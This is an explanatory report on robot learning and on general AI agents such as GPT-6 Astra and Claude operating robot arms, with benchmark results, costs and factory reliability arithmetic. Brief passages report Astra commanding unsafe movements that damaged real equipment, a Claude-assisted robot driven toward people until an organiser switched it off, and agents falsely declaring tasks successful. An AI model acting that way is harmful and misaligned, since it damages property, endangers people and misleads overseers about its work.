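Ye and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, started from a video generator instead. Their model, DreamZero, has 14 billion parameters and predicts the next stretch of camera video together with the movements. They call this a world action model. In principle the prediction has two parts:

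p(video, movements | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(movements | past, video)

The first part predicts what the cameras will show if the robot does as asked. The second works out which joint movements would lead from each picture to the next, which roboticists call inverse dynamics. A model can learn much of the first part from internet video, so it needs robot data mainly for the second. DreamZero learns both in one network by applying flow matching to the video and the movements at the same time.

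Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds. After the robot moves, the software replaces the predicted frames with what the cameras recorded, so errors in the predicted video don't accumulate. Ye and colleagues found that most failures began when the model predicted the wrong scene, which the robot then carried out accurately. They expect better video generators to improve robots' performance, and a small test supports this. The 14-billion-parameter version made 50% progress on easy tasks, while a 5-billion-parameter version made 21%.

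Generating video is slow. On one processor, the first version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. The team cut this to about 150 milliseconds by running the model on two of Nvidia's large data-centre processors, reusing earlier calculations and using fewer flow-matching steps. Going from four steps to one lowered progress at clearing a table from 83% to 52%, and retraining the model to work from blurrier video raised it to 74%. VLAs can run more than 20 times a second on consumer graphics cards. DreamZero's memory also covers only about six seconds, so Ye and colleagues think long jobs will need either a much longer memory or a separate higher-level planner.

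### The shortage of robot data

Robots have no existing collection of examples like the web text that language models learned from, a shortage Goldberg has stressed. An operator usually steers the robot through every example, so the data grows only as fast as operators can work.

| Model | Data from robots under human control | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | 88 hours on Nvidia's own humanoids, plus public collections | 6,500 simulated hours, 827 hours of generated video, film of people at work |
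| π0.5 | About 400 hours on wheeled robots in about 100 homes | Other robots, web pictures and text |
| DreamZero | About 500 hours in 22 places | A video generator trained on web video |
| π∗0.6 | Tens of thousands of hours on many robots | The robot's own attempts |

Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 500 hours a month. Developers have tried several ways to make up the difference besides hiring more operators.

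Simulation produces the most training examples. Nvidia's researchers recorded a few dozen demonstrations, and software cut each one into pieces, each involving one object. The software then adjusted the pieces to fit new object positions, ran the result in a physics simulator and kept only the attempts that worked. In 11 hours this produced 780,000 examples, equal to 6,500 hours of demonstrations. But their variety was limited, because every pre-training example moved an object from one kind of container or surface to another, across 54 combinations.

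The team also used a video generator to make new recordings. They trained it on their 88 hours, then gave it a real opening image and asked for a different action, such as using the left hand instead of the right. A second AI model removed clips that didn't follow the request. Each second of video took two minutes to generate on one processor, and the whole set took about 105,000 processor-hours. Generated clips have no joint readings, so another network estimated them. In tests on a real humanoid with few demonstrations, adding these clips raised the average success rate across eight tasks by 5.8 percentage points.

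Video of people working is plentiful, but it has no joint readings either. For GR00T N1, Nvidia trained a network to compare two frames and compress the change between them into a short code. Clips with similar codes show the same motion, such as a right arm moving left, whether the arm belongs to a person or a robot. The model can therefore learn from video of a person as if the person were another kind of robot. Ye and colleagues tried a simpler version, adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine tasks that DreamZero had not trained on. Its average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, but the standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so chance could explain much of the gain. None of these methods gives robots the sense of touch that Brooks considers essential.

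The variety of the training data also matters. DreamZero made 50% progress on easy tasks after training on 500 hours of mixed activity, but 33% after 500 hours of 70 tasks repeated many times. In the first phase of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework. Black and colleagues found that performance fell substantially when they left out the data from other robots.

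### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A working robot produces data whether or not anyone is steering it, but much of that data records mistakes. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP, a method that lets a VLA learn from its failures as well as its successes.

The robot first attempts a task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake. The team then trains a second network to estimate, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. Each step subtracts one point and a failed attempt subtracts a large penalty, so the estimated value V of a situation is roughly the negative of the number of steps left.

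That estimate allows the software to grade individual movements. The grade, which the researchers call the advantage, is

A = (points over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the network estimates that a robot folding a shirt is 300 steps from finishing, and 50 steps later it estimates that 200 remain. The advantage is −50 − 200 + 300 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first estimate. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 400, the advantage is −50 − 400 + 300 = −150.

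The team retrains the VLA on all the attempts, adding the words "Advantage: positive" to movements above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. When the robot is deployed, its input includes the positive label, which steers it towards the kind of movement that made progress during the attempts. The researchers label every operator correction as positive, though they admit that these vary in quality and do little for overall speed. One round of practice was often enough for a clear improvement.

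RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and cut failures by more than half on varied laundry and espresso-making, according to Amin and colleagues. Physical Intelligence reports that one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The company ran these tests itself, on a fixed station with two arms. The espresso and laundry robots each began with the general model and then got demonstrations and practice for their own task, so an agent that asked for something new would get the general model without that practice.

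People still have to label the attempts because automatic judges aren't reliable enough. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best of thirteen automatic judges scored 0.77 at telling successful robot attempts from failed ones, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. A robot that used such a judge to grade its own practice would learn from many wrong grades.

RECAP doesn't depend on Physical Intelligence's models. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapted it to GR00T for humanoids in shops. The grading network in this version uses only the camera images and the instruction, not the robot's joint readings, so according to the paper, it should work with other VLAs too.

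### New homes, new objects and new tasks

A robot may have to do a familiar task in a new room, use a familiar movement on a new object, or do a task that requires a new movement. Published scores fall as more changes among the room, object and movement, and most include credit for partial success.

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 on familiar tasks in three homes that had contributed no training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten attempts per task. Black and colleagues report consistent success in all three homes, but their scoring is generous. For the dishes, the robot gets one point for picking up each item and one for placing it in the sink, so a robot that lifted all four dishes and dropped them on the floor would score 50%. The team also left out attempts it had to cancel because of robot faults, which a person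 at home would have had to deal with.

The same researchers tested how many different places the training data needed to cover. They trained versions of π0.5 on household data from between 3 and 104 places, gave each version the same number of distinct examples, and tested them in mock rooms. Performance generally improved with more places, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms. This result depended on the other data in the training mix, as a model trained on data from the test rooms without that other data did far worse.

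Some problems persisted in new homes. The robot failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was meant to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. A person watching would notice this repetition at once, and an agent with access to the cameras might too.

Nvidia tested whether a humanoid running GR00T N1 could put unfamiliar objects into an unfamiliar container without any training on that specific task. It scored 11 out of 15 points, with half a point for grasping the right object but failing to place it. After between 15 minutes and three hours of demonstrations for each of a set of table-top tasks, it scored 76.8% on average, against 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, an earlier method that starts without general training. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the scores were 42.6% and 10.2%.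 General training therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed to teach a new task, but a robot that scores 43% would still need supervision.

Ye and colleagues went furthest by testing tasks that were missing from their training data. They count folding a shirt of another colour as a familiar task but folding socks as a new one, because it needs a different movement. All their tests took place in new rooms with new objects. They gave DreamZero and two rival models the same 500 hours of data, and 80 attempts each on familiar and on new tasks. The rival models had also trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots.

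| Test on a two-armed robot | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, new rooms and objects | 62.2% progress | 27.4% progress |
| New tasks, such as ironing or untying a shoelace | 39.5% progress | 16.3% progress |

These percentages measure how far the robot got, not how often it finished. In tests of new tasks on a different robot, a single arm, DreamZero made 49% progress but completed only nine of its 40 attempts (22.5%). Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6 completed five and π0.5 completed three. According to Ye and colleagues, VLAs get partial credit because their training data contains so much picking up and putting down that they often reach for an object and try to grasp it whatever the instruction. DreamZero's developers ran these comparisons themselves, but they chose strong rivals and, in the single-arm test, kept object positions the same for all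 three models.

### Changing a familiar task

A robot can also fail when someone changes one detail of a task it knows. Nvidia's researchers asked their general model, GR00T N1, to put an apple in a basket, with the apple placed to the left of the robot's left hand. The robot picked it up with its left hand, passed it to its right and put it in the basket, though its motion was jerky. They then trained the model further on demonstrations of the task in which people used only the right hand. It became smoother and more accurate, but it failed when they put the apple on the left again.

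Training a robot for one task can therefore make it more reliable at that task but less flexible. DreamZero kept more of its flexibility in a similar test. After further training on folding shirts, packing fruit and clearing tables, it matched or beat the rival VLAs in new rooms, though two of the three comparisons were close.

Most of these results come from the companies that built the models. RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks and a public ranking, gives a check from outside. Each model gets 50 attempts per task, and the success rate counts only attempts that fully succeed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, recorded the ranking of 40 trained robot policies on 10 September 2026. These are the top three and π0.5:

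| Policy | All tasks | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM0.5 | 19.3% | 11.0% | 16.8% | 19.5% | 47.4% | 2.1% |
| GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) | 14.9% | 12.8% | 20.4% | 32.3% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 13.9% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 23.7% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 1.7% |

The generalisation column combines standard and randomised layouts, so it doesn't show how much the changes alone lowered each policy's score. The scores are low partly because the tasks are hard, and a policy trained on real cameras may struggle with simulated pictures. But they are far below what the companies' own tests would suggest, and they are very uneven. The best of the trained policies built a tower in 78.7% of attempts, while none lined up blocks even once in 50 attempts. In the open-ended column, all four failed more than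 96% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model with no training for these tasks, scored slightly higher overall than any of the 40.

Programs written by coding agents may cope better than trained policies when the structure of a familiar task changes, according to Li and colleagues' comparison of results from many studies. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks, one such system, ASPIRE, raised its average success rate from 14% to 62% by recording what each program did, repairing it and saving the repairs for later use. An automated search for better programs added another 10 percentage points. Many of the comparisons are between one team's programs and another team's published scores for trained policies, which is weaker evidence than a direct test. Most of the comparisons were also done in simulation.

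Companies say their newest models need fewer demonstrations. Skild AI's S1 and Generalist's GEN-1.5 take a single demonstration, from a person or a robot, as part of their input, according to Zhang and colleagues. If this works reliably, an agent could teach a robot a new task by sending it one recording. In Figure's Helix, a slow vision-language model guides a fast movement policy by passing it a list of numbers. An agent could read or replace the written subtask inside π0.5, but not Helix's numbers. Zhang and colleagues take their descriptions of all three models from the companies' own reports. None of the three is among the nine best-placed trained policies on RoboDojo, and a company that doesn't release its model can stay out of such rankings.

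## Can a general-purpose AI agent operate a robot by itself?

In 2026, general-purpose AI agents became able to operate robots by themselves for slow table-top work in which nothing moves until the model replies. Agents have used real robot arms to assemble parts, stack blocks and fold towels, with no trained robot policy and no person choosing the movements. Most of these results used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model. It completed 92% of attempts in one simulated test and 22% in another, and its commands damaged equipment when researchers moved from simulation to real arms. Much of the gap between the two scores comes from differences between the tests, and those differences indicate which jobs an agent could take on.

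### Project Fetch

Ilie and colleagues began in August 2025 with an experiment that put people in charge. They randomly split eight Anthropic researchers and engineers with little robotics experience into two teams, only one of which had access to Claude. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's hand controller, then wrote their own program for steering it, and finally tried to write one that would find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

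The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. It gained most in connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. There are several ways to connect to this robot, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method because of a false claim, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Claude's team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. The team also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

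In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone and ran the test three times. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task.

| | Four tasks both teams finished | All five tasks tested | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not finished | 1,136 |
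| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 7 s | 1,045 |

These times overstate the model's lead over a professional, because the volunteers were new to robots and there were only two teams. They show that an agent can now handle the connecting and programming that slows down anyone starting with an unfamiliar robot. Ilie and colleagues don't report how often the researcher refused a command, so it is unclear whether the approvals prevented anything.

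When the model tried to fetch the ball, it moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but with too little control to bring the ball back. Volunteers using the hand controller succeeded after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did the task autonomously. The robot was therefore capable of fetching the ball, and the weakness was in the model's program.

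### How GPT-6 Astra controls a robot one motion at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested the loop of looking, moving and correcting that the ball required. They used the strict form of model as policy, connecting three general models to RoboDojo's simulated two-armed robot with no trained policy in between.

Suppose the instruction is to pick up the scissors. The model first receives a description of the robot, including the directions of its axes, the height of the table and how far the arms reach, along with a short description of the task and how the benchmark scores it. Each turn begins with three colour pictures, one from a head camera and one from each wrist, and 14 numbers that give each hand's position in metres, its three angles and how far its gripper is open. The model gets no depth measurements or object positions, so it has to judge from the pictures how far away the scissors are.

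The model must answer with exactly one call. It can give up or set new values for any of the 14 numbers, such as a lower height for the right hand, with a note explaining why. Ordinary software then checks the target. If the height is outside the permitted 0.7 to 1.565 metres, or the arm can't reach the point, the model gets an error message and the robot stays still. Otherwise the software plans a path for the joints and the robot follows it at 25 Hz. On the next turn, the model gets new pictures and the distance by which the hand missed its target, such as 20 mm. The model has 100 calls, and a second budget that shrinks with the distance the hands travel.

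Because the model sees each result, it can correct itself. In one trial the researchers reversed the signs of all the coordinates without telling the model, although the permitted ranges in the tool description also changed and may have given it a clue. On its fifth call, Astra noted that the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table, so it must have had forward and back reversed. It lifted the scissors on call 19. Of eight layouts it had solved under normal conditions, it solved four with reversed coordinates and three when the software shifted every movement by about 10 cm in a random direction.

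Over 2,100 attempts at the 42 tasks, Astra averaged 22.48% full success, against 19.34% for the best of the 40 trained policies. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, reached 0.88% through the same interface, and DeepSeek-Flash reached 1.92% in a smaller run of 420 attempts. The skill is therefore recent and far from universal among large models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found in July 2026 that leading models completed 0 to 5.5% of the tasks in another simulated suite.

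Astra's skills are uneven, which its average score doesn't show. The next table lists, for each category, Astra's score and the highest score among the 40 trained policies.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.00% | 4.42% |
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 17.00% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 32.25% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 20.42% |

Astra does best when the hard part is working out what the instruction means. It arranged digits to make the largest number in 60% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for the best trained policy, and it solved an equation with blocks in 40% of attempts, which no trained policy ever did. It never completed a Mahjong task that one trained policy completed 90% of the time, although at least once it picked the tile that matched the opponent's. It also failed every attempt to insert tubes into a rack. It built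 a tower in only 2% of attempts, and once knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

Rearranging the scene hurts Astra much less than it hurts trained policies. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculated from the public ranking that trained policies typically keep 12 to 16% of their success rate when the layouts change at random, while Astra keeps 87%. An agent sent to an unfamiliar kitchen would need this robustness more than a high score on a fixed layout.

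The comparison with trained policies isn't quite even, because only the general models received the task descriptions. Worked examples lowered Astra's success rate on 340 matched attempts, from 22.9% to 17.9% when it first saw pictures and hand positions from a successful run in a different layout, and to 12.9% when it read a written account of such a run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have copied positions that were right only for the other layout, but their test can't confirm this.

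### Damage on real arms

Zhang and colleagues also began RoboDojo's official test on real robots, but they stopped after Astra repeatedly commanded unreasonable or unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. They kept records of 33 attempts at 12 tasks, and only one, a bowl-stacking attempt, fully succeeded. They selected these records from around the time they stopped, so 1 in 33 is not a fair estimate of Astra's success rate on real arms.

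The accident could happen because the software between the model and the arm rejects points the arm can't reach but doesn't guarantee that the path is free of obstacles. In simulation, hitting a tower only ruins one attempt, but a real arm can break its gripper or whatever it hits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real robots need safety checks and stopping mechanisms that don't depend on the model's judgement.

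### Why the same model scores 22% and 92%

Three other groups tested Astra within weeks of its release and got much higher figures. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) used RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks in which the robot must remember something, such as which container hides the green cube. As on RoboDojo, the model chose each hand position itself. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 simulated two-armed tasks and let them call movement functions one by one or combine them in Python programs.

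In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) used an agent running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, to control real robot arms. The agent requested images as needed, wrote programs to locate objects, sent movements to the arm and changed its programs when something went wrong.

| Test | Robot | Fully successful attempts by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
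| RoboDojo | Simulated | 472 of 2,100 (22%) |
| CodeActionBench | Simulated | 55 of 75 (73%) |
| Agent as Policy | Real | 64 of 70 (91%) |
| RoboMME | Simulated | 737 of 800 (92%) |

The total for Agent as Policy combines eight versions of five tasks. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of the eight, but each version had only five or ten attempts. Eight successes in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

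Task choice accounts for part of the spread. RoboMME is hard mostly because it requires counting and remembering, and its movements are fairly coarse, so it resembles the half of RoboDojo where Astra does well. The 92.1% score on RoboMME is slightly above the 90.5% that 18 people scored, but the people picked skills from a menu and a planner with perfect information carried them out. Lyu and colleagues used one fixed arrangement of objects for each task and gave each agent three attempts, so their 73% is little evidence of how well agents handle rearranged scenes. Jia and colleagues chose their own tasks and left out ordinary picking and placing because it was too easy for their agent.

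Time also stops in RoboMME while the model works out its answer. A call took 18.3 seconds on average and an episode took 9.5 calls, so the wait came to nearly three minutes per episode. The robot's clock, which excludes this wait, allows at most 65 seconds. In a real room, other things could change during those three minutes, though that doesn't matter if the objects are blocks lying on a table. Time did not stop for the real arms that Jia and colleagues used, but little else in their scenes moved by itself.

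The higher scores also depend on how much opportunity the agent has to fix its mistakes. Jia and colleagues allowed up to two hours per attempt. In one run, a tube fell over each time the gripper released it. The agent looked at the pictures, picked the tube up at a 15-degree tilt, lowered it upright and pulled the gripper away to check that it stood. The whole assembly took 48.6 minutes.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such recoveries are. The study collected Astra's attempts at tasks from 12 sets of robot tasks, in which it had to state the purpose of every movement, such as closing the gripper on the eraser. A second copy of Astra then used pictures from before and after each movement to label it a success or a failure against that purpose. Of the successful attempts, 49.8% contained at least one failed movement. Attempts with no failed movements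 succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those with one or two. By the end of an attempt, Astra had corrected 57.7% of its failed movements, but only about a third of those where a part didn't line up with its slot.

The agent failed most often at grasping. Three out of five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. In almost a tenth more, the agent kept lifting or carrying with an empty gripper.

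Du and colleagues also report that only 0.2% of failures involved the wrong object or order. This figure counts movements that contradicted the agent's stated purpose, so it would miss an agent that misread the instruction and consistently followed the wrong plan. The labels also come from Astra, the same model that controlled the robots. When people independently labelled 400 movements, Astra agreed with them on 79% of outcomes. Agreement passed 90% after the annotators reviewed the disputed cases, but by then they had seen Astra's answers.

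An agent working alone also has to recognise when it has failed. Lyu and colleagues asked each agent to declare success or failure at the end and checked the declaration against a hidden test. Astra was wrong in three of the 57 cases where it declared success (5%). Claude Opus 5, running in the researchers' own software, was wrong in 13 of 49 (27%).

### How much a sentence of help can change

Small additions to the prompt raised some scores from zero to perfect. One RoboMME task, which makes up a sixteenth of the benchmark, involves swinging a cube between targets on the left and right. "Left" in the instructions means the robot's left, but the front camera faces the robot, so left and right are reversed in its image. In an early run, Astra failed all 50 attempts. After Jedlicki and colleagues added a sentence explaining whose left the instructions meant, it succeeded in all 50.

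In a separate test, where Astra picked skills from a menu, the prompt wrongly said that the gripper reopened after pressing a button. Astra kept pressing the button and completed 14 of 50 attempts, but it completed all 50 once the prompt was corrected. Jedlicki and colleagues made the same correction for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and also showed both models pictures more often on five other tasks. Over the 300 attempts affected by these changes, Astra's successes rose from 173 to 289 and GPT-4o's from 52 to 61. The older model gained little, so the changes didn't simply give away the answers.

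Some failures came from unexplained rules. In one RoboMME task, the robot must copy the way someone moved a cube. If the cube was pushed, the benchmark requires the gripper to be open at the end. Astra failed 23 attempts because it declared the task finished with its gripper closed, often when the cube appeared to be in place. Someone who just wanted the cube on the target might not care whether the gripper was open.

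Jedlicki and colleagues made some of these changes after looking at results on the test episodes themselves, so 92.1% is probably a little high. When an agent is put on an unfamiliar robot, somebody has to write down the robot's peculiarities, or the agent has to discover them by trial and error on a real machine.

Sensors can also help the agent. Jia and colleagues' robot had a depth camera on its wrist, which let the agent turn a point in the image into a 3D position. Astra's views on RoboDojo were flat, and Lyu and colleagues deliberately withheld depth. The real arms fitted small parts together, while the simulated ones almost never got a tube into a rack. Likely reasons for the difference include better vision, more time and different parts.

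### Single motions, programs and trained policies

A model that chooses every motion has the most control but also the most work, because each reach, descent and grip needs another call. An agent can instead write a complete program in advance, as in the original form of code as policy. Or it can call a ready-made tool, such as "pick up this object and put it there", and check the result before choosing the next call.

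Ge and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Hexafuture, compared all three on five RoboDojo tasks. Another AI agent first wrote and tested the tools, with some guidance from people. Each tool carried out a full movement, so one pick-and-place call covered the approach, grip, transfer and retreat. Every model had 25 attempts with each method. The table gives the success rate and the average time per attempt.

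| Model | Chooses each motion | Program written in advance | Decides after each tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16%, 13.8 min | 24%, 7.0 min | 52%, 9.4 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32%, 17.4 min | 24%, 15.1 min | 60%, 13.4 min |

The third method's advantage comes partly from tools tailored to particular tasks. One of the five tasks had an almost custom-made tool, which took Astra from 0 to 100% on that task. Without it, Astra's success rises from 20% to 40%, and Opus 5.5's from 40% to 55%. For another task, the team wrote a special pouring tool after a first round with the general one. Even so, the agents that looked again after using each tool did better than the fixed programs that used the same tools.

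A person operating those tools through a screen succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, so the tools were good enough for the tasks. The agents struggled with choosing where and how to use them.

Fixed programs did worse still on real arms. Jia and colleagues adapted ASPIRE, the program-repairing system that does well in simulation, to their robot and had it refine its programs first in simulation and then on the real arm. The finished program for fitting two pairs of parts together worked in all 25 simulated runs but only two of five real ones. The program for building a pyramid of blocks worked in all 25 simulated runs but only one of ten real ones. The agent that decided what to do as it went succeeded in all five real attempts at the first task and all ten at the second. A program can respond only to situations its writer anticipated, and others came up on the real robot.

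A good program would still be much cheaper to run. ASPIRE's program fitted two pairs of parts in 2.9 minutes with no further calls to the coding model, while the deciding agent took 9.2 minutes and cost $4.47. Writing and refining the program cost $18.90, so it would have paid for itself after five runs if it had been reliable. Agents can get part of this benefit by keeping notes. Astra saved its successful grasps and programs after each pyramid, and its average time had fallen by 17.8% by the fifth version of the notes. Astra's notes also raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model that had succeeded in one attempt in five without them.

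The agent can also leave the movement to a trained policy. Jedlicki and colleagues cite a RoboMME project in which Astra planned the steps, a VLA trained on the benchmark carried them out, and another trained network judged when each step was finished. This combination succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 92.1% when Astra chose every motion and 60.8% for the best trained system on the public ranking. The projects differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but on these coarse movements, using the trained policy seems to have lowered Astra's success rate.

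Trained policies should have the advantage in fine work, where the best one scores 20% on RoboDojo and Astra scores 4%. None of these tests combined an agent with a trained policy on precise tasks. An agent that called a trained policy for the last few centimetres would gain the policy's precision and speed, but also its trouble with unfamiliar objects.

### Minutes and dollars per task

Jia and colleagues' figures are the most useful for judging cost because they come from real robot arms and include the model's reasoning, programming and recovery from errors. The averages cover only successful attempts. In the faster version, the agent sends several steps at once and reuses its measurements, and the software returns control to the agent when a step goes wrong.

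| Task on real arms | Original agent | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| Fit eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10, 37.2 min, $16.62 | 5 of 5, 7.6 min, $3.82 |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10, 21.6 min, $11.69 | 5 of 5, 10.0 min, $4.19 |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10, 37.9 min, $21.07 | 5 of 5, 17.1 min, $7.52 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10, 11.1 min, $8.24 | 4 of 5, 3.6 min, $1.69 |
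| Fold a towel, one fold after another | 5 of 5, 50.8 min, $24.14 | Not tested |

The costs cover only what OpenAI charges for the model, not the robot, electricity or the people who set out the objects and judged the results. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the original agent costs about $21 per finished set of four pairs.

The computing costs roughly $21 to $45 per hour of work. The faster version falls within that range because it reduces both cost and time. Binder's estimate that a robot would pay for itself in six weeks assumed labour at $30 an hour and left out computing. At these prices, the computing alone costs about as much as that worker, and the robot takes most of an hour to fold a towel. Agent control in this form makes sense for jobs that nobody is available to do, or for working out a procedure that cheaper software can then repeat.

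Simpler jobs cost less. Astra packed four objects into a box in 6.9 minutes for $2.49, or about 62 cents an object. Jia and colleagues ran an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on their own computers. It also succeeded in all five attempts and took 9.7 minutes. An episode of simulated RoboMME cost 39 cents. Ge and colleagues cite an independent test on real arms in which Astra placed a block in 19 of 20 attempts, averaging 2.5 minutes each.

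A more capable model doesn't always cost more to use, because it can make fewer mistakes and so need fewer calls to fix them. In CodeActionBench, Astra had the highest success rate of nine combinations of model and software, and the shortest median time, about eight minutes per attempt. It cost 15% less in total than Opus 5 running in the researchers' own software, a combination that succeeded 49% of the time.

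Most of the time goes on computation. In the 48.6-minute assembly, the model spent about 33 minutes planning and reasoning, and the arm moved for about 11. With instant answers from the model, running programs and taking pictures would still have taken about 15 minutes. Fewer and faster model calls could make an agent three times faster at this job, but any further gain would have to come from the arm moving faster or making fewer mistakes.

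### What the delay rules out

In RoboMME, an average of 18.3 seconds passed between answers, and one call in twenty took at least 45 seconds. A humanoid's balance controller running at 50 Hz makes more than 900 corrections in 18.3 seconds. A general model can't make corrections that quickly, and in these experiments it never had to. The robot dog's built-in software kept it on its feet, and when Zhang and colleagues had Astra direct a walking humanoid, the model sent commands such as walk and turn. They recorded the humanoid walking to an object and picking it up in 23 seconds, but they didn't count how often this worked.

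The delay also prevents the model from reacting to things that move unpredictably. A rolling ball, for example, will have moved by the time the model has processed a picture of it. Astra took the right object from a simulated conveyor belt in 4% of attempts when the instruction was a picture. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on real arms and a humanoid, operators noted that Astra sometimes described the right correction too late for the robot to make it. The same delay could injure a person reaching across the table, so the system that stops the arm has to run on the robot.

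An agent can still make fast movements if it can prepare them in advance. To throw an object, Jia and colleagues' agent planned the swing and the moment of release, then let the arm's controller carry them out. It hit the target in nine of ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program that moved two simulated hands over a piano 20 times a second. After 32 practice runs, it played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with a score of 0.90 out of 1, slightly above a policy trained for the piece. The same program scored 0.56 on an unfamiliar D major scale, and a separate program for a Chopin excerpt reached only 0.60 after 149 practice runs.

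Timing is difficult for the model even when the simulation pauses during every call. In one such RoboMME task, the robot has to press a button at the moment a sliding cube crosses a target. Astra succeeded in 54% of attempts. In 11 of its 23 failures it pressed too late, and in the other 12 it touched the button while moving into position. The cube slides back and forth on a fixed schedule, so a short program could use the camera to time the press instead of the model. Such a program would be harder to write for the beach ball, which changes course every time the robot touches it.

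## How often robots at work fail or need a person

A failure in the laboratory usually ruins only one attempt, but on a production line the next part arrives even if the robot hasn't dealt with the last one. Companies have used humanoid robots in warehouses and factories since 2024. They often announce how many parts the robots have moved but rarely publish how often a person had to step in.

### What a short video leaves out

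Most laboratory tests report only the success rate, the share of attempts that fully succeed. A factory needs four other measures. Cycle time is the time from the start of one part to the start of the next. Throughput is the number of good parts made per hour, after accounting for failures and stops. Uptime is the share of scheduled time in which the robot is working. The time between interventions is how long the robot works, on average, before it needs a person.

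Suppose a robot starts a new part every 20 seconds and gets 95% of them right. Twice an hour it gets stuck, and a worker takes five minutes to free it. The cycle time alone would allow 180 parts an hour, but the robot works for only 50 minutes of the hour, an uptime of 83%, so it attempts 150 parts and finishes about 142. It works for 25 minutes between interventions.

A two-minute video of this robot would usually show it inserting six parts without a mistake. Viewers would learn that it can do the task, could time its cycles, and might guess that its success rate is high. But they would see neither of the stops, so they would learn nothing about its uptime or how often a worker has to free it.

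A longer run without errors is better evidence, though weaker than it looks. If a robot fails a fraction *f* of its tasks at random, the chance that it completes *n* in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so any failure rate below about 3/*n* remains plausible after *n* tasks without an error. The Shanghai humanoid maker AGIBOT reported 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at a tablet factory, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). By this estimate, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.13%, or one failure in about 760 tasks, which is one every 2.7 hours at that pace. The count must cover more than one robot or more than one task per operation, because CnTechPost gives 18 to 20 seconds for a single operation, and one robot could finish at most 1,600 operations in eight hours at that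 speed.

### Three failures an hour at 99%

In March 2026 AGIBOT (2026) announced that its robots doing precision assembly for the car industry at Joyson Electronics had reached cycle times "as fast as 12.97 seconds" with a success rate above 99%. The average time between failures is the cycle time divided by the failure rate, so a robot that kept up that pace with a 99% success rate would fail about every 22 minutes (12.97 ÷ 0.01 = 1,297 seconds). Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes that interval ten times as long.

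| Success rate at 12.97 seconds a cycle | Failures an hour | Average time between failures | Chance of eight hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.8 | 22 minutes | Almost none |
| 99.9% | 0.28 | 3.6 hours | 11% |
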